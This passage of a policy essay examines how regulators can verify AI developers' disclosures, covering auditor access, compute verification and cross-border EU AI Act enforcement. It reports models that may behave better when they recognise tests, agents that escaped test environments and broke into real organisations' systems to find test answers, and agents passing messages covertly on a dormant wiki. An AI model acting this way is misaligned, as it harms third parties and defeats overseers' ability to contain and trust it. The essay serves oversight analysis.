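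They also want auditors to see the company's code, training methods and internal test results. The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI support this. Querying ChatGPT would not have revealed a flaw in the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, because that system is not part of the model.

Querying a model is a particularly poor test if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk report is that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. An auditor who sees only good answers cannot tell whether the model is safe or has recognised the test. Access to the model's internal calculations might help, though methods for interpreting them are imperfect.

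Companies reply that deeper access creates its own risks. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and evaluators who work inside several companies could carry secrets to a competitor. The Straits Times notes that companies worry about such leaks. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment, arguing that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster progress would be commercially harmful and could show others how to accelerate too. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

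McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep certain findings from the public, but not from auditors, and Anthropic did show METR the evidence. Companies can also reduce the risk of leaks by controlling how auditors work. At OpenAI, the two researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises. Such precautions probably work well for reviewing code and documents, but they make it harder for several independent teams to repeat the same tests. Query access makes this easier, an advantage that its critics tend to underrate.

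Access also does not make an auditor independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. An accountant might have to decline an audit over ties like those METR acknowledges. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them.

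METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that these ties make it merely compliant. Its lack of authority is a stronger objection, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Article 92 would give evaluators appointed by the Commission a legal right of access that the company could not withdraw and that the Commission could enforce with fines. However, METR appears to have had more practice at this kind of review than the AI Office.

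### Records from cloud providers

Many developers train models on rented chips, so another company has records of how the chips were used. Cloud providers already collect this data for billing and to keep their systems running. When one customer rents tens of thousands of chips for weeks and a very fast network connects them, that is a sign of a large training run. More detailed data on activity within the cluster can help distinguish training from other work, such as answering users' queries.

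The hypothetical company's bills would confirm that it used 10,000 H100 chips for 35 days. Running at full speed, the chips could have performed at most 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation is usually 20% to 60%, so the likely total is between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the bills alone would not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. The cloud provider would also have to supply measurements of chip activity or of data traffic between chips. If these indicated 40% utilisation, they would contradict the company's claim of 30%.

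Erben and colleagues consider such checks technically feasible but identify several weaknesses. A company could split its training between cloud providers so that none of them saw the whole run. A cloud provider's records are also less independent if it is closely linked to the developer or part of the same company, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and to carry out checks there the AI Office would need help from foreign governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad.

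They suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to support their figures. This would be worth trying because an honest company could use it to settle a dispute quickly, though it would do little about a company that was hiding a training run.

To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud providers to identify every customer with access to more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order included a basic version, under which American cloud companies were to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. The AI Office could then compare the largest customers with the companies that have notified it of a model, though it would still miss developers that own their data centres.

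### Records from the chips themselves

The strongest proposals would build record-keeping into the chips. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Erben and colleagues cite, software on each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of the training run. An inspector later takes a sample of chips, reads their logs and asks the developer to show which run produced each trace. By repeating a short part of the training, the inspector can check that the recorded data and settings produce those weights. Authorities would also have to track chip sales, because a developer could otherwise train on chips that no inspector knew about.

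Logging a model's weights during training could expose both understated figures and undeclared training runs. If a company claimed to have trained a model on 7.5 trillion tokens but had used more, the logs would contain weights from training stages that it hadn't disclosed. But Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available, and that using it everywhere would take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

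Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested part of this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their method, a developer gives an inspector its training data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For a short time, a model predicts data it has just been trained on better than other data, so the inspector can check each copy for this effect on the data the developer claims to have used. In experiments on small language models such as GPT-2, the method caught a wide range of attempts to cheat. It could in principle verify claims about training data as well as compute. However, the inspector needs the training data, which the largest developers guard closely, and success with GPT-2 does not show that the method would be affordable for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

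More recently, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining six largely independent approaches, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to defeat them. Governments could start with the approaches that rely on people, because these need no new chips.

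## Using disclosures across borders

A regulator needs some power over a developer to check its disclosures, and most of the largest developers are in the United States or China. The AI Act deals with this by applying its duties to companies that offer models on the European market, wherever they train them.

### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. A company in Hangzhou that lets Europeans download a model's weights for free can owe the same kinds of duties as one in San Francisco that sells access through an API. For complete AI systems, the article also covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the Union. If an American agency ranks job applicants with AI for an employer in Munich, the Act can apply to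 the agency even if it never offered the system in Europe.

A developer could try to stay outside the Act with a licence that excludes Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. That company would have to document a model it did not train, using whatever the developer had published.

Most foreign providers must appoint an EU representative under Article 54. The representative checks that the technical file exists, and the AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. That could alert the Office to a problem, although a representative that depends on its clients' fees has a reason not to look too closely. Fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so the appointment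 gives the Office an address and documents but no assets from which to collect a fine.

The final sanction is a request to withdraw or recall a model, which means losing the European market for it, as Soares (2026) explains in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. That loss could cost a company with millions of European subscribers more than a fine. The threat is weaker for a company that earns little in Europe, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

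### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers are the hardest test of these powers. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one of them, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. It also found none from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 reportedly came close to the larger American models in ability. The lab's count of summaries from all countries has since doubled, so the figure for China may be out of date.

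Some of the missing summaries, for older models, are not due until August 2027. An open licence is no excuse for the rest.

Suppose a Chinese start-up releases the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, under a licence that meets the exemption's conditions. The start-up needs neither a technical file nor a representative, but it must publish a summary of its training content. If it doesn't, the AI Office has to write to the company in China. The Commission could fine the start-up, but would struggle to collect the money if the company had no assets in Europe. If ordered to withdraw the model, the start-up could comply by deleting its download page, but European firms that had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

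Italy faced a similar problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its model weights.

The Commission has more leverage over a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services from data centres in Germany. The Commission can also make European customers cautious. For example, a bank that wants to build a product on a Chinese model may ask for the summary before its own regulator does.

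The Commission also sent its August requests for information to Chinese companies, but it has not said which questions they received or how they answered. At least one Chinese developer, MiniMax, has filled in the form.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Commission has gone much further with two American companies. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models had got out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and had entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

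The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organisations. The tests should have run offline, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left internet access open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

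OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the rogue AI agent hacks before they told the public, officials said on 31 July (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but that EU law might.

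A company's first account of an incident can omit important facts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disclosed in a later technical report that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and that staff had decided not to stop the evaluation after another alert in June. The July announcement had mentioned neither warning. These warnings may matter more to a regulator than the breach itself, because they bear on whether OpenAI had adequate procedures and followed them.

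OpenAI's description of the models also changed. In July, it attributed the breach to a combination of models, including the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described an internal research model as the main driver. The change may simply reflect a better investigation, but it has legal consequences because the AI Act applies most clearly to models on the market.

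Other incidents came out less directly. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and has filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about an earlier incident involving the software registry RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The duty to report therefore depends on the company noticing an incident and judging it serious.

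The Commission's formal questions became more specific over the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the August requests covered the security of advanced models in general, including whether companies run them in environments they cannot escape. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

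The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. One of these requests may have been the general one from August.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

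In this case, voluntary disclosure alerted two organisations that had not known about the intrusions and gave the Commission specific events to ask about. Its legal powers let it ask questions that the companies could not safely ignore. But the Commission has published none of the answers, so the public still relies mainly on what the companies and their chosen reviewers have released.

### The dispute over the research exemption

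The companies' best legal defence is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a test meant to be sealed reaches real systems by accident.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters did not foresee agents escaping from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on the moment when a company puts something on the market, and that an escaped research model has never been put on the market.

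A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," a narrower position than some headlines suggested. On this view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

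The comparison is intuitive, but the Act's duties mostly depend on a product being offered, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory has not been put on sale. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing the models as well as from selling or using them. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model can also begin before training does. The Commission told Soares that a provider's safety duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. That is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce during testing, unless the Commission means that the duties exist throughout but it will act only if something escapes.

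Whether an incident counts as pre-release research depends largely on which model was involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market when it took part in the breach, OpenAI cannot easily call the whole episode pre-release research. The argument is stronger for the internal model, which OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's three incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so the answer might differ between them.

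Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that companies might not have to report future incidents. A company that tested only unreleased models, and kept them until it had a better successor, would have the strongest claim to be exempt, even though those could also be its most dangerous models.

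The exemption may protect academics less than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers may be liable under the Act if they publish a model alongside a paper on a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. So a doctoral student who openly shares a small model could face more legal uncertainty than a large company that privately tests a far more capable one.

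Even if the Commission wins this argument, its market powers are poorly suited to the problem. It cannot recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that providers can also say they have shut a model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such requirements would do more to prevent another incident than an order to withdraw an old model. The EU courts would ultimately decide whether the Commission can impose them.

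### What one regulator may tell another

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the same two companies. On 14 October it sent them formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen spoke publicly in Dublin about the EU's requests the same day. The two regulators could save time and catch inconsistent answers by comparing what they receive, but the law limits what they may share.

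Under Article 78, the Commission needs a confidentiality agreement before it can share a provider's information with a foreign regulator, and it does not appear to have announced one. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share some confidential material with foreign agencies that promise to protect it, if they are investigating conduct similar to what American consumer law prohibits. A failure to contain a model during testing may not count as such conduct.

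Companies can remove much of this obstacle themselves by waiving confidentiality, as they often do in merger cases so that authorities in different countries can discuss the same evidence. OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same for an incident report, or send the report to several regulators at once. This would save a company with a good explanation from having to repeat it, though a company that has told two regulators different things would probably refuse.

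Governments also cooperate through their AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, which helps small institutes learn how to evaluate models. The network has no power to demand documents from companies or to pass on documents its members hold.

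Bilateral agreements have similar limits. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and the AI Office made an arrangement with Singapore's institute that November. These cover research and evaluation, but not the exchange of enforcement files. A British tester could tell an American colleague how to measure whether a model can escape a test environment, but neither could expect to see what OpenAI told the AI Office.

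### What a country without such a law gains

The clearest benefit is access to whatever the law makes public. A Kenyan newspaper can read the training-data summaries that companies publish for the EU and the safety frameworks they publish for California. It can check whether a developer names its crawler and, if so, block it. It can also quote the developer's promises back to the developer.

Disclosures made abroad can also help a government decide what to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's list of incidents, OpenAI's agents affected Australian systems too, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australia's government decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law instead of a general AI act. Its authorities could still use what OpenAI published to ask about Australian victims under privacy or computer-crime law. Those questions would have been much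 harder to frame if OpenAI had published nothing.

A government can also ask for a document that it knows a company has already written. Kenya's health ministry has no right to the documentation that OpenAI must give European downstream providers, but it could require a copy before signing a contract. Providing one would take OpenAI little extra work. The size of the contract still limits the ministry's leverage, and private citizens don't have this leverage because they have no contract to offer.

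People elsewhere may benefit from changes that companies make for Europe. A developer that improves its test environments because of the AI Office's questions is unlikely to use worse ones for models it sells in Nairobi. But European rules are designed to address harm in Europe. The Commission asked which incidents had affected organisations in the EU, and it had no particular reason to ask about Kenya. A country that relies on disclosures made elsewhere gets only the information that other regulators requested.

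Direct notice matters most to victims. Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and two of them would not otherwise have known. But a developer that files an incident report under the AI Act does not have to send it to a company in Brazil whose systems its model has entered.

### Which bridges exist

Governments and standards bodies have several ways to make a disclosure written for one country useful in another, some already in use and others only proposed.

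| Bridge | Status in December 2026 | What it can carry across a border | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | In use | A company's account of its own practices | Nobody checks the answers |
| NIST's mappings to other frameworks | Published for several, including Japan's and Singapore's | Which parts of two frameworks cover the same subject | A match in subject is not evidence of compliance |
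| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023; auditors certify companies against it | A certificate that a company has a system for managing AI | Covers the organisation, not a particular model |
| ISO standard based on NIST's documentation draft | Proposed | A common set of fields for describing a model | Probably years away |
| Mutual recognition of model disclosures | Proposed | One regulator's acceptance of another's review | Requires similar duties and real checks on both sides |
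| International register of incidents | Proposed | Reports of significant incidents | No body exists to run it |

The Hiroshima questionnaire is the nearest thing to a common disclosure format. Version 2.0 lets companies refer to tools and metrics in an OECD catalogue, so a Japanese and a French developer could identify the same test by the same name, which would make their answers easier to compare. A regulator could use a company's report to prepare questions but would be unwise to accept it as proof.

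NIST's crosswalks are tables that match parts of its AI Risk Management Framework with parts of another document. A company that has kept records for NIST's outcome on testing can look up the corresponding item in Japan's guidelines for business and reuse those records, which saves work, particularly for a small company without lawyers in Japan. However, NIST based its comparison with the AI Act on the Commission's original proposal, which predates the rules on general-purpose models. The comparison is therefore little help with a technical file or a training-data summary.

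ISO/IEC 42001 is more demanding, because an outside auditor examines whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and corrected failures. The certificate is recognisable in many countries, but a company with a certified management system can still have a badly documented model. Certification also does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only European harmonised standards can do that, and none yet covers the duties on general-purpose models.

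An article in Tech Policy Press proposes building on the EU's paperwork by treating evaluations, structured documentation and incident reports as one pipeline that produces evidence other regulators could reuse. It directs its recommendations to the AI Office, the European standards bodies and the network of AI institutes. Reusing this evidence seems more promising than designing another questionnaire, since the largest developers already have to produce it for the EU, but the most useful parts are confidential.

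Mutual recognition would be the most far-reaching option. The EU already has agreements with several countries under which each side accepts the other's tests of certain products, such as telecoms equipment. The AI Act allows for agreements that would let foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems, but has no equivalent for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has a one-sided version that lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but this does not extend to foreign rules.

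Recognition makes sense only if both sides ask for similar things and check the answers. The EU and California might eventually accept each other's incident forms, because the forms overlap. The EU could hardly accept an unverified Hiroshima report in place of a technical file.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body that would set standards for containing models and keep a register of significant security incidents. They want the register to become public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A register would particularly help countries that have no AI regulator, but governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and require companies to report it. A month before the proposal, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI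 and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

### The dispute between Brussels and Washington

The US government began objecting to European digital rules before the AI Office had the power to enforce any. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI, and American diplomats in Brussels then lobbied against the Code of Practice. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI as a possible target.

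President Trump complains that the EU uses these rules to take money from American companies. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, he accused the EU of "robbing" them and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). He could make the same complaint about a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic.

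The Commission usually replies that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and applies the same rules to every company there. According to TVN24, Virkkunen also argued in October that countries now reluctant to regulate AI would soon return to the idea, because serious incidents would otherwise follow.

The August requests support the Commission's claim of equal treatment, since they went to companies in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. That claim will be harder to defend if the first formal cases concern only American firms while most large Chinese developers have not published a training-data summary. The incidents are a good reason to begin with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google also disclosed in September that one of its models had entered three companies' systems during a test, and Virkkunen has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to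 the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The Commission would need to explain why it treated Google and Meta differently. Virkkunen also wants Europe to develop its own models so that it does not depend on American or Chinese ones, and an American critic can present that as the real purpose of the rules.

American politicians are divided. After the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents.

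Congress had three larger proposals before it in early December and had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could help an organisation in Hugging Face's position.

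Any of the three would also give the AI Office an American counterpart with its own legal powers. The two regulators could then negotiate the confidentiality agreement that Article 78 requires and compare what a developer had told each of them.
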